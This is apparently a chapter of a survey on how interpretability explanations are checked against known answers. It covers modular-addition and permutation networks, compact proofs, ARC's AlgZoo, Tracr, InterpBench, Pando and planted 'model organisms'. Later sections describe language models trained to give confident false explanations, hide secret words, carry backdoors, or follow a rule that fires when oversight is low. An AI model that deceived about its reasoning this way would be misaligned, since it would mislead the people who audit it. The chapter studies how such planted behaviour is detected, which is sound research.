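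The formula describes what the neurons output but doesn't explain how they multiply cosines. These neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Later work found that a group of them can approximate the product the way a sum of thin strips approximates an area.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether other networks add in the same way. They called the method above the *clock* and trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, and the other had constant attention that did not depend on the inputs. Both kinds embedded the numbers on circles, so a researcher who looked only at the embeddings would probably have concluded that both used the clock.

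Only the ordinary transformer did. The clock has to multiply a cosine from one input by a cosine from the other, and attention provides that multiplication. The network with constant attention instead averages the positions of *a* and *b* on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center, so the network can work out the sum by finding which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices, and Zhong and colleagues called this method the *pizza*. For one frequency, its score is

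score(*c*) = |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between *a* and *b*. With *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. When *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is so close to the center that the line is hard to identify. The network compensates by using several circles, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With only its main circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

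The researchers isolated each circle and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Grading explanations by how much variance they account for is therefore risky, since a wrong algorithm scored 75% here. A different test separates the two algorithms more sharply. In a pizza network, a small change to either input's vector affects the scores in the same way, but in a clock network the effects differ. The similarity between the effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

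Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention at settings between constant and ordinary. The networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which the researchers left for later work. Since they varied the attention setting on purpose, the 34% figure is weak evidence about ordinary transformers. But it does mean that "small transformers add with the clock" can't safely be used as ground truth for a network that nobody has checked.

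*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result for recovering a number from its remainders after several divisions. On this view, an agent that reports a clock in a pizza network has the abstract algorithm right and the implementation wrong. A grader should give it credit only if the question is about the abstract algorithm.

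In modular multiplication, the choice of analysis hid a network's structure. Researchers had found that networks trained on this task seemed to use every frequency at once, and they concluded that the algorithm was different from the one for addition and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent use of every frequency to the choice of coordinates. Multiplication becomes addition once each nonzero number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵, which equals 2. When the analysis orders the numbers by their exponents, the network's frequencies become sparse again and its neurons group cleanly by frequency.

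### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

Clock and pizza describe different networks, so both explanations can be right. A harder dispute arose over networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. A network receives two of them and must output the single permutation equivalent to doing one after the other. In the version that *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes, the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and must predict the results for the other 8,640. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no attention.

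Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use a more general form of the method for modular addition. A *representation* assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices matches combining their permutations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer by multiplying the product by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adding up the diagonal of the result. That sum is largest when the result is the identity matrix, which happens when the candidate is right. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), twice the score that Nanda and colleagues found.

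In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. One assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix, and the other 1 or −1. Replacing the scores with these two components lowered the test loss by 70%. Networks trained from different random starting points used the same general method but chose different representations. The researchers concluded that interpreting one network isn't enough to predict which circuits another will contain.

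Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron responds to a *coset*, which in the simplest case is the set of all permutations that move the object in one given place to another given place. Suppose a neuron detects whether two permutations together move an object from fifth place to first. The permutation applied first moves the object from fifth place to some place *j*, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for *j* = 1 to 5. The other permutation moves an object from some place *i* to first place, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for *i* = 1 to 5. The contributions cancel exactly when *i* = *j*, which is when the object that started in fifth place ends up in first.

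When the contributions don't cancel, their sum may be positive or negative, and a ReLU neuron outputs zero when it is negative. The network therefore also needs neurons with the opposite signs, which rule out answers because they are active only when the object has gone somewhere else. The 25 combinations of starting place and final place together identify every permutation of five objects.

Stander and colleagues tested the account on 128 networks. Removing the neurons that did not concentrate on any coset left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. Swapping the lookup tables for the two inputs cut accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's contributions cut it to zero, but reversing both made no difference, as the cancellation account predicts. The loss fell when they replaced each ReLU with an absolute value, which equals the sum of two ReLUs with opposite inputs. They found no evidence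 that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied the same kind of network and found structure that both earlier groups had missed. Under the 4 × 4 representation, the 120 permutations shuffle five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A neuron's response to an input depends on where the permutation sends one of these vectors. Many permutations send it to the same place, so the response is constant on a coset. The response is also a combination of entries from the permutation's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response has this vector form exactly when it has both properties reported by the earlier groups.

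They also wrote down how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account had fully done. For inputs *x* and *y* and a candidate answer *z*, one circuit's score is

score(*z*) = −Σ (*b* · *Mb′*) × ReLU(*a* · (*b* − *b′*))

where *b* and *b′* each run over the five vectors, *a* is a fixed vector that differs between circuits, and *M* is the matrix for the permutation *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹. When *z* is right, *M* is the identity. If the vectors have length 1, *b* · *b′* is 1 when the two are the same vector and −¼ otherwise. The ReLU term is zero when they are the same, so the pairs with a product of 1 drop out and every other pair adds to the score. When *z* is wrong, *M* moves some vectors, and some pairs of different vectors now have a product of 1. Some of these pairs have a positive ReLU term, which lowers the score.

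Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size, which the earlier matrix account did not explain. The formula explains the difference by the number of vectors each representation shuffles. The common one shuffles five and needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the rare one shuffles at least ten and needs 100.

Chughtai and colleagues' matrix explanation and Stander and colleagues' coset explanation both passed peer review, but an answer key based on either paper would have marked the other's explanation wrong. This happened with a network about as simple as possible, for which researchers had every input and a full mathematical theory of the task. An explanation can evidently pass ablations and targeted interventions and still be incomplete. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*,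 use the dispute to argue that researchers should keep reviewing explanations after publication instead of relying on a single round of peer review.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Wu and colleagues settled most of the dispute with a method that doesn't need a reference answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had developed it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is, but that proof is long and requires no understanding of the network. Someone with a correct explanation of how the network works can guarantee a high accuracy with a much shorter calculation.

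A *compact proof* therefore measures an explanation by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound, meaning how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues estimated length by counting arithmetic operations. The proof must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. The faithfulness tests on the indirect-object circuit were much less strict, because they replaced the unexplained parts with averages or values from other sentences.

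The networks that pick the largest number have a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times more for each increase of 1) and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks and compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on their accuracy. Running a network on every input takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives its true accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that treats attention and copying separately and ignores the order of the numbers takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that uses more of the explanation takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

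The guarantee falls because the real network's weights deviate from the explanation in many small ways with no apparent pattern. These deviations nearly cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all push in the same direction. The more components a network has, the faster these worst cases add up. A low bound can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is right but the leftover noise is hard to bound.

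Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the right answer's lead over the next-highest score. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must get that input right. The idealized network treats all inputs alike, so checking it takes a single run. The program always gives a valid lower bound on the real network's accuracy, though a false explanation can make that bound lower.

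The explanation based on five vectors guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation. For example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and others used a different vector *a* for different pairs. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. The explanation based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. The coset account could still be true, because the researchers had to decide how to turn it into a calculation, and they acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic in places.

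Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions by Stander and colleagues on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction as before. Those interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak support for it. With compact proofs, a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, while a low one is only weak evidence against it. A grader would therefore benefit from using both interventions and proofs. All 100 networks also had the two properties that the earlier papers reported, so without the proofs, Wu and colleagues might have claimed to understand every one.

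### AlgZoo and the cost of full understanding

The networks in AlgZoo are a harder test. ARC trained them on four simple tasks, and has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These recurrent networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each. A network with *d* hidden neurons that reads *n* numbers has *d* + *d*² + *nd* parameters, so one with two neurons that reads two numbers has 10.

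ARC requires an explanation to give a structure-based estimate of accuracy, which it calls a *mechanistic estimate*. For a network that chooses between ten positions, "10%" is a mechanistic estimate, though a poor one. Random sampling with the same amount of compute is hard to beat. If a network is 95% accurate, running it on 1,000 random inputs gives its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points.

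ARC also uses *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Checking that a weight is positive, when it could as easily have been negative, adds one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. ARC adds these bits to whatever surprise remains about the accuracy once the estimate is known. An explanation amounts to full understanding if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network. The idea is that training can account for only that many bits of coincidence, so an explanation that has to assume more has missed a reason why the coincidences occur together.

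The 10-parameter network passes. It has to identify the smaller of two numbers. Its neurons are ReLUs without bias terms, so the plane of input pairs divides into wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the network's two scores has the form *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, with both coefficients positive. In four of the six wedges, the network is always right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they agree to about one part in 2¹¹. The error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

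The surprise comes to about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 for the larger coefficients in the four wedges, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about that many bits but has not measured the number directly, so the claim of full understanding rests partly on judgment. From the explanation, ARC also learned how to choose weights that make the network correct on every input.

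The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region separately would no longer count as an explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the input. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights so that one check could replace several. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that this meets the standard for full understanding, but says it more or less does. A version with weights set by hand reaches 99.99% accuracy.

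The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the most recent one, and another holds the amount by which the most recent number exceeds that maximum. The other three hold the maximum with one particular number left out, minus the most recent number, or a close variant. Leaving out a number is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate.

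By the standards of most circuit analyses, this would be a success, because it identifies interpretable features that are enough to build a working network. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons with those in the handmade one, and the 11 neurons it has not explained are more densely connected. Its descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and it has no account of how the errors combine. So the analysis does not explain well why the network is right 95.3% of the time and not, say, 80%. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. The estimates must hold on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so that no one can win with a lucky guess. ARC would regard success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks as a major breakthrough.

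Like compact proofs, ARC's standard is attractive for scoring agents because it gives partial credit without a human answer. But an agent that found those five neurons on its own would score about as badly as one that found nothing, even though it had done good interpretability work.

### Whether there is one true explanation

An explanation is *identifiable* when the evidence favors it over all others. The circuits from the copying task were not identifiable, but the search program might have been the cause. In tiny networks that compute logic gates, a computer can try every possible subcircuit, which rules out this cause.

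Researchers studied a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every way of keeping some of the neurons and connections, and found several subcircuits that gave the right output for all four possible inputs. For many pairs of these subcircuits, each used a neuron that the other didn't. Choosing the smallest subcircuit didn't single one out, because some had the same number of connections but were wired differently.

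Testing on more inputs didn't settle it either. The best candidates remained hard to tell apart when the researchers added noise to the inputs or multiplied them by ten. In a second network, trained almost without noise, the candidates differed more, but one subcircuit held up better under noise and another did better on unusual inputs. Some subcircuits even got closer to the correct output than the full network did, which is a bad sign for a test meant to find the part of the network responsible for its behavior.

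These results show that input-output behavior can't identify a circuit, even when researchers know exactly what function the network computes. Interventions inside the network give more information but may not be enough. Lan and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues, who argue that several distinct circuits or high-level algorithms can match the same behavior equally well. Lan and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Sutter and colleagues on *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a network implements an algorithm by checking that interventions on the two have matching effects. That work suggests the test can become too permissive to be informative unless researchers restrict which parts of the network may correspond to which parts of the algorithm.

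What a network does is still a matter of fact. The XOR network has one set of weights and performs one calculation on each input. It is harder to say which part of it "is" the XOR circuit, because several parts would each be enough and the full network may use all of them. A compact proof avoids this question because it concerns the full network. Wu and colleagues also showed that the matrix and coset accounts were compatible, which comparing lists of components would not have revealed.

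Researchers can avoid much of the trouble by limiting an answer key to questions that have one answer for a given network. For modular addition, the key could cover which frequencies a network uses and whether its score for the right answer depends on the distance between *a* and *b*. Both can be computed from the trained network. The frequencies vary between training runs, so an agent could not recite them from a published paper. But an agent that knows the literature can answer these questions by repeating a known analysis, which is much easier than explaining the remaining 11 neurons in ARC's network, for which there is no answer key.

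## Models built to contain a known mechanism

Researchers chose the task for each small network in the previous section, but the method came from gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Several groups then had to work out the method, and some of them disagreed. The main alternative to hand analysis is to decide on the method first and build a network that uses it. A rule or algorithm that researchers deliberately put into a model is a *planted mechanism*. They can plant one by setting every weight by hand, by constraining the training, or by training an existing language model on examples of a rule. In general, the more a model built this way resembles an ordinary one, the less its builders know about how it works inside.

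### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language designed to describe what transformers compute. RASP has two kinds of instruction. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-and-aggregate instruction averages the values at selected positions, as an attention head does.

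This program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "x a c x" it gives:

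| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of which values depend on which. The marks depend on the letters, and the fractions depend on the marks and the positions.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the alphabet and the length of the text are limited. With texts of three letters, the fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
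3. It translates each instruction separately. The marking instruction becomes an MLP layer and the averaging becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these pieces to layers. The MLP layer has to come before the head that reads the marks. A transformer alternates between attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the model gets four layers, and the first and last do nothing.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses. In this model each position carries 14 numbers. Twelve of them encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.
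6. It writes out the weight matrices.

Attention cannot select positions as cleanly as a program can, so Tracr multiplies the head's attention scores by 100. The selected positions then share the attention almost equally, and the others get almost none.

The builders of a compiled model know what every component does and what every number in the residual stream stands for, so they get a complete answer key with almost no extra work. Other researchers have used Tracr models to train decompilers, which translate weights back into programs. But compiled models are unusual in that most of their weights are zero, and a tool can find their variables by reading the residual stream one number at a time. RASP programs also produce one definite output, while heads in a language model typically raise or lower the probabilities of several words. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled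 models as "a minimum bar".

"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" also tries to make its models more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream, with all other weights fixed. Training rewards the compressed model for matching the original's output at every layer as well as at the end. The running-fraction model worked about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14. A compiled sorting model also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. The average cosine similarity between them stayed around 0.8, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The original used a separate direction for each place an item could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the place as a single number. Training one matrix was therefore enough to make the program an inexact description of the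 model.

### Training a network to follow a known program

The models in *InterpBench* also come from gradient descent, but their training includes checks that they follow the program. The paper calls the method *strict interchange intervention training* and the resulting models *semi-synthetic*. It starts with a compiled model and a new transformer with random weights, which usually has more attention heads than the program needs, up to four per layer. It pairs each working component of the compiled model with a component in the same layer of the new model, choosing the heads at random. Training then applies three penalties, which the running-fraction task illustrates with "x a c x" as the main input and "a x c c" as a second one.

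For each pair of matched components, the alignment penalty replaces the component's output in each model with its output on a second input, then penalizes any difference between the two models' answers. Suppose the component is the MLP layer that marks each "x". The second input's marks are 0, 1, 0, 0, so the compiled model answers 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, even though its input is still "x a c x". The new model must give the same wrong answer, which it can do only if its own MLP layer supplies the marks.

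The strictness penalty covers the unpaired components. Training patches one of them in the same way, and the new model must still output 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, the right answer for the main input. An earlier version of the method lacked this penalty, and unpaired components often contributed to the computation. The third penalty is the ordinary one for wrong answers when nothing is patched.

The collection has 86 models, and researchers have since scored interpretability agents on its circuits. Eighty-five of the models follow RASP programs, 26 of which GPT-4 wrote. The last follows a simplified indirect-object circuit with three steps: find the repeated name, pass on its position, and raise the score of the other name. Researchers built that model from a hand analysis, so the circuit correctly describes it even if it doesn't correctly describe GPT-2 small.

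Gradient descent trains semi-synthetic models from a random start, so their weights look much more like those of ordinary networks than compiled models' weights do. On the running-fraction task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weight histograms of the compiled model and a naturally trained one was 6.87, compared with 0.16 for the semi-synthetic model. The researchers also ran ACDC on all three types of model at a range of settings and measured accuracy after removing whatever ACDC rejected. Over five tasks, the accuracy of the naturally trained models correlated at 0.80 with that of the semi-synthetic models and at 0.57 with that of the compiled ones.

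In exchange, the answer key has become less detailed. It gives the step that each head or MLP layer performs but not how the component performs it, because training doesn't constrain a component's inner parts. Whether the key appears correct also depends on the kind of ablation used to test it. When the researchers patched components outside the circuit one at a time in the 16 models they studied most closely, the answers almost never changed. The largest effect was in the running-fraction model, where patching one component changed 9% of the answers. But when they replaced the outputs of all the outside components with their averages at once, that model's accuracy fell to zero, counting an answer as right if it was within 0.05 of the original. Even with a margin of 0.25, which is generous for a number between 0 and 1, it got only 84% right. On the 14 tasks with discrete answers, accuracy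 after this ablation ranged from 63% to 100%.

The researchers point out that ablating many components at once can push a network far outside its normal range. The strictness penalty had also tested only one outside component at a time, so several could still matter together. For 69 of the models, the researchers changed the training so that each test patched each outside component with 50% probability, which discourages components from backing each other up.

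Building models this way can also bias comparisons between interpretability methods. On InterpBench, ACDC did clearly better than Subnetwork Probing, a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons on hand-analyzed circuits had not separated the two. But the InterpBench models had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they passed every patching test. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients and ACDC doesn't, so part of ACDC's lead may come from the way the models were made. A more careful gradient method, EAP-IG, did about as well as ACDC.

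### Knowing the function but not the mechanism

It is much easier to train a network on a known function and leave the method to gradient descent, but then only the function is known, not how the network computes it. Two challenges that an interpretability researcher set in 2023 are examples. For the first, he made up a rule that labels about half of a set of handwritten digits as 1 and the rest as 0, and trained a small image network on the labels. For the second, he made up a rule for pairs of whole numbers and trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs. He then asked others to recover the rules by studying the networks.

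The networks got 95.6% and 97.3% of unseen examples right, so neither had learned its rule exactly. The transformer's mistakes clustered along the curved edges between the regions labeled 0 and 1. The rule therefore can't fully describe what the transformer computes, and the researcher who wrote it had no reference description of the transformer's method to check entries against. He required entries to include a mechanistic explanation with enough evidence. Contestants could find the rule by any means, such as looking at which pixels matter, and search for the mechanism afterwards. Anyone can check a proposed rule against the labels, but he and a colleague had to judge the explanations.

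With modular addition, an answer key that contained only the function would accept a clock explanation of a pizza network.

### Rules planted in language models

For most mechanisms planted in language models, researchers know what function the model computes but not how it computes it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues used such models to study when an investigator learns more by looking inside a model than by talking to it. They planted rules in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. Each rule is a decision tree, a series of questions about an input that leads to "yes" or "no". The inputs describe a car someone might buy, a film someone might watch, or a request that might break a policy, and each has ten fields, such as price or color. A tree of depth *d* uses *d* of the ten fields and contains 2*ᵈ* − 1 questions, so a tree of depth 4 has 15. In one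 tree, for example, one path leads to "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70.

The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept the models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time. They also trained a third of the models to output the true reason for each answer, and another third to output a confident false reason based on fields that play no part in the rule. The rest got no training in explaining their answers. There are 20 models for each combination of depth, topic and type of explanation, for a total of 720.

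The investigator gets a model's answers to ten random inputs and has to predict the model's answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule from the ten answers and any extra information, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule. The investigator follows a fixed procedure and can't choose its own experiments, so it isn't a full interpretability agent. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over depths, with a margin of error of about two points.

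| Information added to the ten answers | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

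Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true, but was slightly worse than using no tool when they were false. Of the tools that look inside the model, only gradients and relevance patching helped. Gradients measure how much the answer would change if each input word changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Three other tools did not beat the ten answers alone by a meaningful amount: the logit lens, which turns intermediate vectors into words; a sparse autoencoder, which splits them into features with descriptions; and circuit tracing, which builds a graph of influences between such features.

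Zhong and colleagues also analyzed the importance scores that several of the tools assign to the fields. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in its relevance patching score, but 2% of the variation in its logit lens score. The identity of the field accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens score. The logit lens therefore showed mainly which fields the model was processing, and very little about which of them determined the answer.

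The three types of explanation guard against a common mistake in such tests. If a model will state its rule when asked, a tool can seem to work merely because the investigator using it asked better questions. The researchers express this as a limit on how much a tool can improve accuracy:

gain ≤ √(*I*/2)

where *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next answer, beyond the ten answers, the explanation and the new input. When *I* is zero, no investigator can gain anything from the tool.

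The gains in Pando are small. At depth 4, ten answers are too few to pin down 15 questions, and every method scored between 57% and 61%. Relevance patching still helped the investigator name the right fields at that depth, scoring 57 out of 100 against 34 for the ten answers alone. A simple program that never looks inside the model scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings. It assumes that the rule is a decision tree and takes a vote among trees that fit the ten answers. Knowing the form of the planted rule therefore helped about as much as having the gradients, which makes the gains look even smaller. An auditor of a real model doesn't know the form of what she is looking for, but an agent that has practiced on many Pando models might learn to assume a decision tree.

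Zhong and colleagues also let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve the investigator. It ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours for roughly $600. It raised the investigator's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.7% on the models it practiced on and from 79.2% to 80.6% on the other topics, but found no new source of information.

Pando's answer key gives the fields and thresholds that determine a model's output, but the researchers do not claim that the models store explicit decision trees. The key can therefore be used to score a statement about what a model does, but not a claim about which heads do it.

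### Traces of planting

Language models with planted behaviors are common in safety research, where they are called *model organisms*. They are useful stand-ins for real models only if they are as hard to interpret as models trained in the ordinary way. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that they are often easier to interpret. They studied 33 planted models built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six kept a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

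The researchers ran each model and its original version on the opening words of 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the planted behavior, and averaged the difference between the two models' internal vectors in the middle layer. They translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the planted model's vectors while the model wrote. The output resembled the training data. With the difference added, the cat-loving model wrote about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

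They gave these results to an interpretability agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. A second language model graded the agent's reports against the truth. The agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of the planted models and got most of the details right in 30%. For an agent with 50 prompts but no difference vectors, the figures were 39% and 1%. With no prompts, the agent with the difference vectors still identified the purpose in 82%.

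Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so a model can lower its training error by always leaning toward that subject, whatever the text. As evidence, removing the difference made the planted models worse on their training data but made two of three models better on ordinary text. Training a model for general chat, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data reduced the traces sharply, even with one part web text to ten parts planted data. With equal parts, the agent's average grade fell to the level of a failed identification. But mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well, especially one built on Llama 3.2 1B, so a builder may have to choose between planting a behavior firmly and making it hard to find.

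In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training more broadly. They used seven training techniques to build 61 planted models from two small language models. The usual technique is to train a finished model on examples of the behavior. Their more realistic technique mixes the planted examples into the stage of the model's original training when it learns which of two responses people prefer. They also made 96 variants by training models to imitate the planted ones (distillation), and tested four interpretability methods on the resulting models.

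How easily the methods found a behavior depended strongly on the training technique, the behavior, the underlying model and how the researchers had generated the training examples. Much of the variation remained after they accounted for how strongly each model showed the behavior. The realistic technique and distillation often produced models that were harder to interpret than the usual ones. Anyone who reports that an agent finds, say, 90% of planted behaviors needs to say how the behaviors were planted, because a score on models made one way predicts little about models made another way. Benchmark builders can also use this variation to make a test harder without changing the answer.

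### Networks written by language models

A newer method returns to writing the weights directly. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had written a network of 20,486 weights that plays a simplified version of the arcade game Breakout. It wrote the weights in one reply, without running any code. A team at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment over three days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the MIT experiment. To check that Astra was not recalling a network from its training data, the team also asked for networks that play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. These averaged 515, while the network for standard Breakout scored almost nothing on either version.

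Astra appears to design a strategy and then compile it into weights. Its Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights. Two first-layer units register the ball's direction, four others compute where it will land, and the second layer steers the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues gave the network's weights and the rules of the game to two agents, one built on Astra and one on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's latest model, and asked them to turn the network back into a Python program without running it. One agent finished in about four minutes and the other in about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested, and both agents' accounts of the units matched the design Astra had described. Older models could write such strategies as code before they could write them as weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored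 580 but a network that scored only about 31.

Writing weights works less well when no short program can do the task. Astra's networks for recognizing handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. A method that compares each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%, and a network of the same size trained in the usual way gets 97%.

Goworek and colleagues also tested how well Astra can read the weights of trained networks. It correctly named the game for all of the MIT team's game-playing networks, but a person could also see the game's layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer. Goworek's team then trained networks on three games of its own. Astra recovered where the objects are on the board but missed most of the rules. It worked out that one network's input showed nine holes in a grid and recognized Whac-A-Mole, but it thought the player hits a mole by stepping on it, when the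 network had learned to stand still and strike. When asked which of two small language models contained a planted backdoor, Astra picked the right one in all 10 runs if the backdoor was there from the start of training, and in 7 of 10 if it had been added at the end. It never found the trigger phrase.

A language model can now produce, in a single reply, a working network with a description of what each unit does, for tasks more varied than those people usually write in RASP. This makes networks with known mechanisms easy to obtain, but they are also easy to read. GPT-5.6 Sol decompiled Astra's Breakout network perfectly, though it cannot yet write a strong one itself. Goworek and colleagues suggest that written networks could become test cases if models learn to write weights that look more like trained ones. Training a written network further could produce such weights, but the compressed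 sorting model suggests that the description might then stop being true. The team's results are preliminary. Most tests had one to five runs, and the models being tested wrote most of the analysis code.

### What planted answers can test

Models with planted circuits are especially useful for counting false positives, because researchers know which components should not matter. An agent that names one of those components has made a mistake. With a hand-analyzed circuit, the agent may be right and the published circuit wrong. *InterpBench* patched each component of GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences and found that some heads outside the published circuit had larger effects than some heads inside it. Patching the first MLP layer, which the original analysis did not study, changed nearly every answer. Researchers can also train a model to give a false account of itself, as they did in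 *Pando*, and test whether the account misleads an agent. An ordinary model may give a false account too, but researchers don't know for certain what the true one is.

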